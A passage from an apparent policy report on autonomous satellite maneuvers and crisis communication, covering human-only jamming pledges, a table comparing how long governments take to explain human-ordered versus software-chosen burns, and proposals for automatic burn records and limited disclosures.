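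Such a promise would have broken the chain of events in the worked case at two points, when Blue's guard set off and when Red's inspector began to jam. But outsiders can't verify that a military is keeping it. A reaction within seconds would be suspicious, though a person might have approved it in advance. A military that expected an enemy to jam its links would be reluctant to give up automatic responses, and an opponent might not believe that it had given them up.

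The promise could also make an accident worse. If Red had said that only people could order jamming, and a software fault then started a jammer, Blue would have good reason to think the jamming was deliberate. A government that makes this promise therefore needs a quick way to admit a malfunction.

### Why autonomy slows the answer

If software chose a maneuver, the government has to find out why, whereas someone in the government already knows the reason for a maneuver that a person ordered. The times below are guesses for a satellite in low Earth orbit that is out of contact when another government asks about its maneuver.

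| Step | A person ordered the burn | Software chose the burn |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign trackers notice it | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Their government agrees on a question and sends it | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| The satellite comes back into contact | Not needed | 1.5 hours |
| Engineers read the logs and find the cause | Not needed | 2 hours |
| Officials decide what to disclose and reply | 1 hour | 1 hour |
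| Total | 4 hours | 7.5 hours |

With six hours available, the first answer would arrive in time but the second would not. In GEO the satellite could stay in contact, which would cut the second total to six hours and leave no margin. The logs also may not explain the burn. They can show which rule triggered it if the system used fixed rules, but if a neural network chose it, they may show only the network's inputs and outputs.

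Designers could shorten the search by having the satellite send a brief record with each automatic burn, giving the rule that triggered it, the reading that set off the rule and the next planned burn. Governments would also need to exchange messages quickly, because a register updated after several months can't help with a burn from an hour ago. Secure World Foundation (2026) told a UN committee that frequently updated tracking data may need more agile platforms than data that rarely change.

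Officials may also hesitate to give the true reason, because it could teach a rival how to trigger the same response again. They could immediately send a more limited message, saying, for example, that the burn was automatic, that they are investigating and that the satellite will not maneuver for the next 12 hours. The other side could check that promise by tracking the satellite. But a government can make the promise only if it can still command its satellite. If it has lost the link, it would have to admit during a crisis that it doesn't control a spacecraft heading for a rival's warning satellite.
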